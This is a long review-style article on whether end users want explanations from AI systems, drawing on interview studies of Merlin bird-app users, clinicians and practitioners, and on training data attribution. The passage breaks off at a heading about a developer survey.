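# Do End Users Want Explanations from AI Systems? Evidence on What They Expect, What They Use, and Whether Training Data Can Serve

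## What an AI explanation is and who it is for

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an explanation is information that accompanies a system's output and is meant to help a person understand why the system produced it. The field of explainable AI developed around models that nobody can understand just by inspecting them, such as neural networks, which may use millions or billions of numerical parameters to turn an image or a sentence into a label or a reply. Explanations range from a coloured overlay on a photograph to a paragraph of text, and different people want them for different reasons.

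Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads, identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Suppose a birdwatcher uploads a photo of a small brown bird and the app wrongly identifies it as a House Wren. An explanation could show her that a twig in the background influenced the answer more than the bird did, which would be a reason to reject it. It could point out the markings that separate two similar species, so that she needs the app less next time. It could also show that the photo was too blurred to use, or give her something specific to report to the people who maintain the app. All four uses came up in interviews with 20 Merlin users for *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022).

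The birdwatcher is an end user because she uses the system for a task and took no part in building it. A developer, who builds, trains or debugs the model, has other questions about the same mistake, such as whether somebody mislabelled the wrens in the training photos. The developer can correct the labels and retrain the model, while the birdwatcher can only decide what to do with the answer on her screen.

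Much of the research on AI explanations has served developers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) examined how organizations used explanations and found that most deployments served engineers debugging a model. Chatbots have since begun showing their reasoning to the general public, but research habits have changed less than products have. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found 128, or 0.7%, that included any kind of study with people.

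Whether end users want explanations tends to get confused with whether they use them, whether they benefit from them, and whether training data makes good content for them. Each question needs its own evidence. People may say they want explanations and then not open them. They may read them with interest and decide no better, or come to believe the wrong species more firmly. Even if some explanations do help, training data, here the photos from which the model learned, may or may not be good content for them compared with a confidence score or a highlighted region.

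### Forms of explanation

Kim and colleagues drew mock-ups of four forms of explanation for how Merlin identifies birds in photos. Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a photo, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, with red over the regions that counted as evidence for the species. An example-based explanation shows the user other cases, usually training photos similar to her own. A concept-based explanation lists features in words, such as a long beak, and marks each one as evidence for or against the species. A prototype-based explanation draws a box around part of the user's photo, such as the wing, and pairs it with a similar part of a training photo.

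Feature attribution also works on text, where it gives scores to words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a running example of a fact-checking claim that places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA. When a model checks this claim against a passage of evidence, the highest scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Scores for single words don't show how parts of the claim and the evidence relate to each other, so some methods score pairs of phrases instead. These methods would link "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence.

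A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the app would have displayed a different wren if the stripe above the eye had been paler. This helps explain why the system gave one answer rather than another, which a heatmap can leave unclear. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), by Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, a doctor raised this problem. Given a highlight over the lower lungs and a prediction of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the doctor still did not know why the answer was not pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung.

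Language models have added new forms of explanation, written in ordinary prose. A written rationale is a free-text justification of an answer ("the bird has a short, upturned tail, which is typical of wrens"), and the model may write it before the answer, after it or together with it. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, which the user may see in full or as a summary. When identifying a bird, for example, the model might list candidate species and rule them out one at a time. Researchers introduced reasoning traces mainly to make models more accurate, and their use as explanations is disputed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls them a "particularly contested" approach, though it acknowledges that anyone can inspect them without technical training.

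A cited source is a document that the system offers in support of a claim, such as a link to a field guide's page on wrens. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, judge a citation by whether the source fully supports the claim beside it. Researchers call this "attribution", but they also use that word for tracing an output to training data. A training document may shape an answer without supporting it, and the web page that does support the answer may have come from a search tool and never have been in the training set.

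Sun distinguishes three criteria for judging any of these forms of explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed, plausibility is how coherent and convincing people find it, and utility is whether it helps them reach a goal. Plausibility is the easiest to measure, since researchers can ask readers for ratings. Measuring utility requires a task with right and wrong answers.

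Faithfulness is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the model's true reasons and compare the explanation with them. Researchers therefore change the input and observe the effect. They delete the words an explanation highlights to see whether the model's confidence drops, or keep only those words to see whether the prediction stays the same. For a written rationale, they insert a word that flips the answer and check whether the rationale mentions it. For a reasoning trace, they can plant a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether the trace acknowledges it. These tests do not all measure the same thing. When Sun and her co-workers trained models to do better on one test of reasoning traces, the gains did not consistently carry over to others.

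An end user has most reason to care about utility, and the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues for judging models' own written explanations by whether people can use them to make informed decisions and act. Faithfulness still matters, because a fluent rationale that has little to do with the model's computation can persuade the birdwatcher just as well when the species is wrong as when it is right.

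### Trust, reliance and joint performance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The birdwatcher may distrust the app and still follow it because she left her field guide at home.

Trust calibration means trusting a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, so more trust is not in itself an improvement. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) ask whether people's trust matches what the system can do under the conditions they encounter. In one of their skin-lesion cases, a classifier gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, and its heatmap overlapped by 90% with an expert's outline. But a separate reliability score, based on how well the image fitted the training data, was only 11. A viewer with well-calibrated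 trust would hesitate to rely on the classifier in this case, even though the heatmap looked convincing.

Overreliance is accepting an incorrect AI output, under-reliance is rejecting a correct one, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Suppose the birdwatcher had already decided that the bird was a House Wren, and the app correctly displays House Wren. About ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a scheme that would count her agreement as appropriate reliance, although she may have paid the app no attention. Another ten used a stricter scheme, which counts only cases where the person's first judgment or the AI's output was right, but not both. The stricter scheme requires a record of participants' judgments before they saw the output, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected.

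Calibration and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a system's predictions. That count alone doesn't show whether a user knows when the system is right or always follows it.

Complementary performance sets a higher bar: the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state it as a condition on errors:

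error of the pair < the smaller of (error of the person alone, error of the AI alone)

If the birdwatcher alone misidentifies 30 birds in 100, the app alone misidentifies 20, and the two together misidentify 24, the app has helped her, but she would have done better to copy it every time. Their joint performance counts as complementary only if they misidentify fewer than 20. Ferrario and colleagues list several weaknesses in this measure. Nobody can compute it until the right answers are known, so it can't help someone who is still making the decision. It also ignores how large the gain was and how much time it took, and two poor performers can meet the condition by doing slightly better together than either does alone.

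### Training data attribution

Training data attribution measures how much particular training examples changed what a model does on a given input. Its standard definition is a thought experiment, and sometimes a real one, that goes by the name of leave-one-out retraining. Train the model on all the data. Train it again without example *i*. Then compare the two models' loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, on one test case:

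influence of example *i* = loss on the test case without *i* − loss on the test case with *i*

A positive result means that the example helped, since the model does worse without it. A negative result means that the example did harm.

Suppose a simple model predicts the mean of its training values, which are 2, 4 and 9. Its prediction is 5. The true value of the test case is 6, and the loss is the squared error, so the loss with all the training data is (6 − 5)² = 1.

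| Example removed | Prediction | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | +8 |

The training value most similar to the test case is 4, and the model does slightly better without it. The most influential value is 9, which is further from 6 but raises the average. A person who asked for "the example behind this prediction" and received the 4 would see a value close to the test case, but it would poorly explain where the prediction came from.

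In the toy case, removing either 2 or 4 alone lowered the loss by 0.75. Removing both leaves only the 9, so the prediction becomes 9 and the loss rises by 8 to 9. Influences do not simply add up, which is one reason to study groups of examples. Another is the criticism that removing a single example from a modern neural network's training set often has no statistically significant effect, which Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) relay in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*.

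In real models too, a training example's similarity to the input differs from its influence on the prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and examined its prediction on one image of a 7. Some of the 7s in the training data were drawn in a way that made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. Koh and Liang give two reasons why influence differs from similarity. Examples that the model fits badly have more influence, as the 9 does in the toy case. An example also has more influence when few other examples counteract the change it makes to the model.

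Similarity is still a fair first guess at which training examples influenced a prediction. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the images with the most influence on a prediction are likely to look like the test image. But a document can also resemble a question without containing anything that would help a model answer it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented functions, so that they knew exactly which documents could have supplied each answer. They then added decoys that copied the wording of the test question ("The output of f2(67) is") but concerned an unrelated function.

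The distinction between similar and influential examples matters when reading studies of end users. Kim and colleagues defined their example-based explanation as training photos important to the output, and named influence methods as the way to find them. But the caption shown to participants described the photos as those the model considered most similar to the user's own. Participants who saw the mock-up were therefore reacting to similarity, and the study doesn't show how they would react to an influential photo that looked nothing like their bird.

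Leave-one-out retraining takes too much computation for everyday products. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a check of just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Chance differences between training runs can swamp the effect of one example, so the check used 50 random seeds. Each seed required one model trained on all the data and 50 models trained with one example left out, for a total of 2,550 training runs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats retraining as the ground truth but intractable in most practical settings. Working tools therefore estimate influence with faster methods.

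### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews reveal people's reasons, as well as uses that no researcher had thought to ask about. But they involve few people, often ones the researchers already knew or could easily reach, so they cannot show how common a view is. Interviewees can also wish for something without giving anything up for it, so they may overstate what they want. They may also understate it, because people may have needs they are unaware of and would not name if asked, an idea Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues borrow from design research.

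Surveys can show how common a stated preference is, meaning what people say they want rather than what they choose or do when they have to give something up. Choice tasks get closer to actual behaviour because people must accept less accuracy or speed to get an explanation, but the system is usually imaginary. Records of behaviour, such as clicks and reading times, show what people do with explanations that are available to them. These records don't show why people open an explanation, and those who do may gain nothing from it.

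Only a controlled experiment, which gives some people explanations and withholds them from others, can show that explanations cause better or worse decisions. But these experiments are often unrealistic. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay people or paid online workers, many of whom worked on tasks outside their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Technical tests can establish whether a method finds the training examples that changed an output, but not whether anyone would find those examples helpful, because no user takes part.

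The evidence is unevenly spread across these kinds. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies and counted 46 purely quantitative experiments, 19 purely quantitative surveys and 19 studies that used only interviews. Of the 46 experiments, it identified one as a field experiment, in which people used a system in their own lives for four days.

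## Interviews with people who use AI systems

Few interview studies have asked people about explanations for an AI product they already used. Kim and colleagues did so in July and August 2022, in video calls of about an hour each with 20 users of the Merlin app. Nineteen of them used it at least once a week, so they could describe times when it had worked and when it had failed.

The researchers advertised for participants on a birding chat server, in a group for people who apply AI to conservation, in their own university's chat groups and on Twitter. They then chose respondents with a range of knowledge. Seven participants knew little about birds, and seven had been birding for more than a few years or worked with birds. Five used or studied AI in their daily lives, and two had not known that Merlin used AI.

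### Curiosity and effort

Participants filled in a questionnaire covering ten categories of questions a person might have about an AI system. The categories included what data the system learned from, how well it performs, why it gave this answer and not another, and what it would do if the input changed. For each question, participants could mark that they had a good idea of the answer, that they were curious to know more, or both.

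Nearly all participants marked nearly every item, and Kim and colleagues concluded that participants wanted to know everything about the app's AI. The combined result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it includes people who ticked only that they already knew the answer.

The interviewers then asked participants how much effort they would make to find out, and the participants became less enthusiastic. Ten of the 20 would not go far out of their way. Some would read documentation if it was easy to find, and one would happily ask the developers questions given the chance but would not contact them. Another preferred the app to stay a black box, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

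Those willing to do more were mostly people who worked with AI. Two would have written to the developers, and a third wanted to get some data and experiment. Three others were curious because they cared so much about birds. They wondered, for example, how the app handles mockingbirds, which imitate other species. But one of these three was also listed among those who would not go out of their way, and another had little interest in how the app reached particular answers.

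A design team that relied on the questionnaire would try to explain every aspect of the system. The answers about effort suggest that most users would never look for these explanations, though they might read some if they were shown them. Even in these answers, people were only predicting their own behavior.

### What users asked for before they saw any explanation

The differences between experts and beginners mattered less when the interviewers turned from the app's inner workings to how participants used it outdoors. All 20 participants wanted information that would help them get better results from the app. They said so before seeing any mock-ups, so they were not reacting to the designs. But the questionnaire may have prompted some of the requests, since it was in the same part of the interview and had a category on performance.

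Eight participants wanted the app to display its confidence. One asked for a percentage because they could not otherwise judge how likely the answer was to be right. Another would have accepted a warning that the match might not be exact, or a broader answer such as "some kind of wren".

Six interviewees wanted to know what the app was good and bad at. Several had already tried to find out by playing it the sounds of other animals and their own bird impressions, or by shortening a recording or removing its location to see whether the answer changed.

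Four participants wanted more detailed answers. One wanted the app to highlight the seconds in which it had heard each species, because it is hard to match each sound to a name on the screen when several birds sing at once. Three wanted it to specify the type of sound. A species may have several songs as well as alarm, flock and juvenile calls, and a user checking the app's answer has to listen through them all.

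Most of these requests are not for an explanation of how the model reached its answer. A confidence score shows how sure the system is but not why, and a list of known weaknesses describes the system as a whole. The highlighted seconds come closest to one, since they would show which part of the recording the answer was based on. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, reviewed 48 articles and found a similar pattern. Developers needed information about a model's internal operations, while end users needed information about its results and behaviour.

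People may trust a confidence score more than it deserves. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed participants three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they accounted for them. One gave reasons in words, one described its moves without giving reasons, and one displayed the numbers that determined its choices. Participants with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted trust in the numbers, and those with the background were more prone to it. A percentage next to "House Wren" is easier to interpret than a robot's internal values, but a birder still cannot tell from the screen whether answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time.

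### What users meant to do with explanations

Kim and colleagues then showed participants three real Merlin photo identifications. In the first, the app correctly identified an Evening Grosbeak. In the second, it labelled a Marsh Wren as a House Wren, a mistake that experienced birders also make. In the third, it wrongly answered Ruby-throated Hummingbird, an error no person would make. They presented the four forms of explanation for these photos one at a time, in random order, and asked participants what they liked, what they disliked and whether they wanted to see each form in the app.

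| Intended use | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Learning to identify birds without the app | 14 |
| Deciding when to trust the app | 7 |
| Supplying better photos and recordings | 4 |
| Giving feedback to the developers | 3 |

Researchers most often say that explanations are meant to help people decide when to trust a system, and participants had clear ideas about how explanations would do this. They would trust an identification more if the heatmap showed that the app was using the right parts of the photo. They would trust it less if the app turned out to be relying on something other than the bird, or if a list of concepts included a long beak when the bird's beak was short.

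Twice as many people wanted to learn from the Merlin app. One pointed out that beginners usually learn from mentors, and that access to mentors depends on social connections and privilege. Kim and colleagues suspect that people want to learn from Merlin because it is better at identifying birds than most of its users. They do not expect people to use every kind of AI system this way, since many automate tasks that people already find easy.

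The wish to learn is also weaker evidence of demand for AI explanations than the count suggests. A person who wants to recognize wrens needs accurate information about them, whether or not the model used it, and a field guide could provide that. If the model had relied on a twig in the background, a faithful explanation would not help that person recognize wrens. Participants knew that the app might use different features from human experts, and most did not mind. One hoped that it would discover field marks that people had missed.

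Four interviewees wanted to give the system better inputs, which users already tried to do. One avoided blurred or obstructed photos, chose side-on views, and sometimes raised the contrast before uploading a picture. An explanation of why an identification failed could show users what to change next time.

The three interviewees who wanted to give feedback all worked with AI. One imagined tapping a highlighted patch of tree to report that it was not part of the bird. Another wanted to tell the app that a different photo looked more like theirs than the ones it had chosen.

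### Verdicts on the four forms of explanation

Fourteen participants named prototype-based explanations, with their boxed and matched parts, as a favourite. Participants liked that these explanations compared parts of birds as birders do when they teach each other, and that the boxes showed exactly where to look. Five found the display cluttered or hard to see. Others objected that some matched parts were useless, such as the feet, which distinguish very few species.

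Participants also liked concept-based explanations, again because they divided the bird into parts. But the concepts were too general for people who knew birds well. Birders don't use terms like "white body" and "long wings", and one participant suggested "rump", "wingbars" and "underbelly" instead. The numbers attached to each concept put others off, and one person asked whether 1.7 was good. Three people liked the total score, though, which they took as a measure of the app's confidence.

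Participants disagreed most about heatmaps. Some found them quick to understand and attractive, while ten complained that they were too coarse because they coloured almost the whole bird. One wanted to know why the red area was important, which a heatmap cannot show.

The ten complaints are partly about a heatmap that the researchers drew themselves. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed every explanation and told participants so. A heatmap generated from the models might have been sharper, or it might have highlighted the branch. One participant thought the researchers' heatmap showed why the app had mistaken the Marsh Wren for a House Wren, because it did not highlight the white eyebrow that separates the two species. This was a sensible account of a real mistake, but the heatmap was not based on the app's computation.

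#### Example-based explanations

Everyone found it easy to understand the example-based explanations, which showed similar training photos of the species the app had named. Four participants thought these explanations would help them decide whether to trust an answer, because they could compare the birds themselves. One of the four called them more collaborative than the other types of explanation for that reason.

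Eight people described the same explanations as uninformative. Merlin already showed sample photos of any bird it named, and four people felt that the photos in the explanations added little. They understood that the existing photos were part of a fixed description of the species, while those in the explanations would be chosen based on the user's picture. Two still preferred the existing photos because they were better pictures.

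The other main complaint was that a row of similar photos does not show what makes them similar. Five participants found this form of explanation too general or impressionistic, and one said it "kind of tells you nothing". Without knowing which features mattered, they could not learn to recognize the bird or know what to photograph differently.

Comparing the photos also takes skill. A participant who worked with AI and knew a lot about birds warned that beginners would get the difficult cases wrong, because the candidate species differ only in small details. A beginner who has just photographed a Marsh Wren might look at four photos of House Wrens, which are also small and brown, and feel reassured that the app had identified the bird correctly. If so, experienced birders, who need the app least, would be best able to use the examples.

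A participant who knew the research on explanations objected instead that showing similar photos was "cheating interpretability" unless the app really made its identifications by grouping similar photos.

Participants seem to have objected to comparing photos without guidance, not to training data itself. The most popular explanation also contained training photos, but its boxes showed people what to compare.

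Kim and colleagues proposed a combined explanation for Merlin. The app would draw a few boxes on the user's photo, and tapping a box would open the matching part of a training photo with a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Birders would help choose which parts to include, and the numbers would be optional.

Some participants worried that explanations could do harm. One feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would lead learners to accept it and build up false knowledge. Another thought that explanations might encourage people to stick with a wrong identification, and that their mistakes could then end up in the app's data. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

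### Everyday systems

People take up birding partly for the pleasure of telling species apart, so Merlin's users may be unusually willing to look at explanations. Interviews about more ordinary software have found less interest. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective* (Wang et al., 2025), a study from Georgia Tech, found that people did not readily accept explanations in everyday AI applications. When they did want an explanation, they wanted one that fitted their situation and helped them adapt to the system. The study treats not using explanations as a legitimate choice that designers should support, and discusses other ways for people to manage uncertainty about an AI system.

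*Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012) reports two older studies that suggest why people might decline explanations. It looked at systems already in use whose mistakes had only minor consequences for the user. In interviews, 21 people tended to expect too little benefit from an explanation to justify the effort of viewing it. People could also sometimes understand a system without an explanation.

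Fourteen people then kept a diary for two weeks, and they wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. At that rate, someone who wrote one entry a day would have wanted an explanation about once in the two weeks.

A diary has an advantage over an interview here, because people write close to the moment when they would have had to stop and read an explanation. But the overall rate can be low even if people strongly need explanations on a few occasions. *XAIR* (2023) suggests what those occasions might be. It studied explanations in augmented reality, where digital information overlays the user's view of the world. In a survey, 89.7% of respondents wanted explanations, but follow-up interviews showed that they needed them mainly when the AI's output was new to them or looked wrong. Some who knew little about AI had not realized what explanations could be used for.

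This favours explanations that appear only when users ask for them. *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Haque and Islam, 2023) reports similar preferences from focus groups on recommendation systems. Participants wanted short, non-technical, personalised explanations, with further information on demand. They also wanted to know how the system used their personal data, which does not come up in the Merlin results.

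People may even dislike some qualities that researchers recommend for explanations. *"Good" XAI Design*, another Georgia Tech study, examined how 87 end users responded to such qualities in everyday scenarios. Participants valued comprehensibility most. Contrastive explanations, which show why the system gave one answer rather than another, appeared to have a negative effect overall. This may depend on the setting, since a doctor choosing between two diagnoses can use the contrast, while someone choosing a film may find it extra reading.

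### Clinicians

Doctors have stronger reasons than app users to want explanations, since they must answer for what happens to the patient. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive care clinicians and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive care group imagined an alarm warning that a patient was at imminent risk of cardiac arrest, which they had not suspected. The emergency group imagined a patient who looked well but whom the system ranked as high-risk.

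All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinical features lay behind the warning. They would compare these with their own judgment and use them to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. One junior clinician would still use an unexplained number, but would give it less weight. The features also had to be relevant to treatment. Highlighting a patient's age would waste doctors' time if they would treat the patient the same way at any age.

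The clinicians also wanted certainty scores, partly so that the system could withhold alerts when certainty was low. Hospital software already interrupts them so often that they speak of alarm fatigue. They did not expect perfect accuracy and would accept a weaker model if they could see why it fell short. Their continued use of a tool would depend on whether it repeatedly proved right about their own patients.

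Tonekaboni and colleagues also asked about example-based explanations, which the clinicians understood as finding similar patients. They did not find this appealing for intensive care and emergency medicine, where they would have no time to read about other people, but they saw more value in it for diagnosis. Some were curious about how doctors had treated the similar patients and how it had turned out, which is information about treatment rather than the model.

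Besides time pressure, the clinicians raised the problem that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, while two who look alike can have different outcomes. The usefulness of a list of similar patients therefore depends on how similarity is defined. The birders had complained that the photos did not show what made them similar, and for a doctor, not knowing this could affect treatment.

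For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. The pathologists wanted something broader than an explanation of each case. They wanted to know at the outset what the system was good and bad at, what its designers had optimized it for, and what point of view its predictions reflected. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, which is easier to use if you know that colleague's standards and how closely they match your own.

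Participants made similar requests in *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), a later study of 11 clinicians in the Netherlands. When asked about three kinds of explanation, they tended to prefer feature scores, which they could take in at a glance. This simplicity made some of them suspicious, because they thought a complex medical decision should not be reduced to a few bars on a chart. One objected that counterfactual explanations would draw attention away from the patient in the room and towards hypothetical ones.

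Five of the 11 raised the model's background without being asked. These clinicians wanted to know which data the developers had used to train and test the model, how they had validated it and how large the sample was. A doctor who asks whether the training set included enough young patients wants to know whether the model suits the people on the ward. A hospital could answer that in a one-page document, without tracing any individual prediction to individual records. The next section covers a separate set of ten interviews about that kind of tracing.

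In the Dutch study, three of the eight clinicians who discussed trust said it would come automatically once a device had been tested, certified and approved. Doctors already rely on laboratory equipment without knowing exactly how it works. Another clinician said, in effect, that trust was not enough, because the doctor remains responsible for a decision they had not reasoned out themselves. Certification could address doubts about the device, but it would not give that doctor any reasons to offer the patient.

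### How the questions shaped the answers

These studies are all small, and their participants were not typical users. The Merlin interviewees answered an advertisement and spent an hour talking about an app they liked. The Toronto clinicians were a convenience sample who already followed developments in medical AI. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in explainable AI were more likely to accept their invitation. Such recruitment probably exaggerates how much people want explanations, though it should have less effect on the reasons they give.

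Mock-ups can also exaggerate it. The designs shown to Merlin's users lacked the oddities of real output. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) used real explanations generated by algorithms, and people without technical training found them mostly insufficient for understanding the model's output. Experts found them more useful because they could check the model against what they already knew.

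The interviews themselves also create interest. Three Merlin users became more curious about the AI during their interviews, and Kim and colleagues judged that they had not been very curious in ordinary use. The Toronto interviews opened by asking clinicians what explainability meant to them, and the Dutch interviews opened with a short introduction to explainable AI. These openings probably made it harder for participants to say that explanations were unnecessary.

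*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what people say about an AI assistant when explanations are not the topic. The experiment tested how the timing of help affects people's opinion of the assistant. Its 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles by clearing a path for a red car, and 44 of them could get help from a program that took over and moved the cars. Each second cost a participant one cent, and each move by the program cost five cents.

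Afterwards, participants answered open questions about what they had disliked and what the AI should do differently. Five emphasized the need for explanations. One wanted a commentary on the moves so they could continue from where the program had stopped. Another suspected the program of making bad moves on purpose. The program always followed a shortest solution from the current position, so even the moves that some participants called random or pointless brought the solution closer. A brief statement of the plan might have corrected that impression.

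Five of the 44 participants, about 11%, volunteered the idea, though the study's questionnaire partly prompted them by also asking them to rate how interpretable the AI was. Many participants made the more basic complaint that the program was too slow. Time cost a cent a second, so an explanation that took ten seconds to read would have cost as much as two more moves.

The share of people who want explanations seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask. It was 89.7% when *XAIR* asked directly and about 11% when Luo and colleagues left people to raise the subject themselves. The 7% from Bunt and colleagues' diary study is a share of occasions, not people, so it could describe the same population as either of the other figures. Someone can want explanations to be available but only want to see one a few times a month.

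The age of the studies also matters. In 2012, an explanation was usually an extra screen that the user had to open and interpret. The Toronto and prostate cancer interviews of 2019 concerned systems that produced a score or a label, and the Merlin interviews ended three months before the release of ChatGPT. Today, a chatbot user who doubts an answer can ask for the reason in the same conversation, and many products automatically show a reasoning trace or links to sources. This removes much of the effort that discouraged people in the older studies, although a written reason may not reflect what the model computed. The 7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people want explanations from a chatbot, and records of what they open and read are better evidence than what they say when asked.

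## Interviews and a survey about training data as an explanation

Merlin's users saw four forms of explanation, one of which was training photos. Nguyen and colleagues focused on training data. Between June and September 2023, they interviewed ten practitioners for 30 to 60 minutes each about their work with AI, the part training data played in it, and what they thought of training data attribution. They looked for people in fields that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk, including health care and employment, because they expected explanations to be particularly relevant there.

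Six of the ten interviewees built models. The other four were end users, two in human resources and two in health. The researchers recruited from their own network and required at least a month's experience with machine learning. None of the ten knew of training data attribution, so their opinions of it were first reactions to the interviewer's description.

### What the four end users wanted

One of the human resources workers had been using a chatbot for a month to improve their written English and look things up. When they tried to learn about an unfamiliar subject, they did not know enough to judge whether to believe the reply.

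The other worked at a company with its own chatbot and trusted the chatbot enough to send colleagues to it with simple questions. But the colleagues often asked the wrong questions. This person wanted the chatbot to tell people why it could not answer a question well, so that they could ask it more precisely.

One of the health workers also used chatbots to write in English and come up with research ideas. Nguyen and colleagues report that the three chatbot users, as a group, were interested in training examples that gave them more information related to a request or helped them ask better questions.

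The other health worker was a doctor in Switzerland who used a prediction model to help with diagnosis. The doctor wanted to see training cases similar to the patient's to judge how far to trust the prediction. They were also curious about the training data in general, but called looking into it a "luxury" because it takes time. They would hardly be able to look at explanations even if the software offered them, and thought it "absolutely unrealistic" to go back and forth with the system.

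None of these wishes requires training data attribution in the strict sense, which measures how the model would change without a given training example. A search for similar scans would find the cases the doctor wants, whether or not they had influenced the prediction. An ordinary search engine can supply further reading on the topic of a request, and a help page could explain how to phrase a question.

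The doctor could still learn something from attribution that a similarity search could not provide. If the cases that most influenced a prediction had wrong labels, that would be a reason to doubt the prediction, even if the most similar cases looked reassuring. But the doctor would have to examine the influential cases closely to notice the wrong labels, and had already said there was no time.

### Two readings of the same interviews

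The 2023 paper concludes that end users do not necessarily prioritise training data but are "open to" it as a means of explanation. The group's second paper, from 2024, returns to the same ten interviews and concludes that training data is generally not interesting to end users. It considers attribution better suited to developing models, and the rest of the paper's research is about developers.

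Both conclusions have some basis in the interviews because they draw on answers to different questions. The two human resources workers did not know what data their chatbots had learned from, and they said it did not matter much for their work because they could not change it. But when the interviewers described a system that would show relevant examples alongside an answer, they could think of uses for it.

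Neither conclusion shows how common these attitudes are. The claim that training data is generally uninteresting rests on those two people, and the doctor was interested but too busy. The claim of openness rests on all four, but even if only half of all end users were open to the idea, four chosen at random would all be open to it one time in 16. The four came from the researchers' network, not a random sample. Before the interview, they also went through an information sheet that described the study's aim as making research on training data attribution serve real needs, and few people would call the whole idea useless after reading that.

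People can also express general approval of explanations without getting any from their tools. The 2024 paper lists five participants who agreed that explanations were useful in their work, and two of them used chatbots that offered none.

There may have been fewer than four end users. The health worker with the chatbot had six years' experience with machine learning and also used clustering, a technique that sorts data into groups. The 2023 paper classifies this person as an end user, but the 2024 paper lists them alongside developers who struggled with data quality and limited computing power, and among those who wanted to find faulty training data.

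The interviews support the narrower conclusion that some end users can name a use for related examples once somebody has explained the idea, but may not have time to use them. The doctor's answer deserves the most weight because it was a practical objection from someone who liked the idea. The group had good reason to turn to developers, whose need was easier to identify, but it had not found that end users have no need. The 2024 paper still suggests that training examples could help end users calibrate their trust.

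### What developers want from training data

The six developers had much more to say about training data, because they spend much of their time on it. Several used standard model designs and put most of their effort into selecting and cleaning the data. When a model failed, they usually found the cause in the data. They described missing or wrong labels, outdated records, dates that software had read as whole numbers, and training data that no longer resembled the data the model received in use.

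Their ideas of an interesting training example reflected these problems. One wanted to find mislabelled examples, and two mentioned examples unlike the rest of the data. Others wanted examples close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change would alter the prediction. One developer doubted they would learn much from any single example in a large dataset and would have preferred to look at whole collections.

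An end user who learns that a mislabelled scan influenced a prediction can disregard the prediction but has to leave the repair to developers. Reporting the problem may not achieve much. According to the interviews, AI systems often lack a way to give feedback, particularly when an organization has bought them as finished products. The doctor also tended to raise concerns only after problems had accumulated.

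End users know things that developers need to know. One developer admitted that they could not tell whether their model was doing the right thing and relied on the business side to tell them. A doctor might recognise at once that a training case has the wrong diagnosis, and a developer would know how to remove it. A tool could let doctors flag suspect cases for developers, but the doctors would be doing unpaid maintenance and might not benefit for months, if at all.

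Another developer used explanations to win over customers, and found that feature scores helped convince people who would have been happy with a model's accuracy but not fully confident in it. These end users receive an explanation because someone else wants them to accept the system, which is a poor basis for calibrating trust.

### A survey of 31 developers

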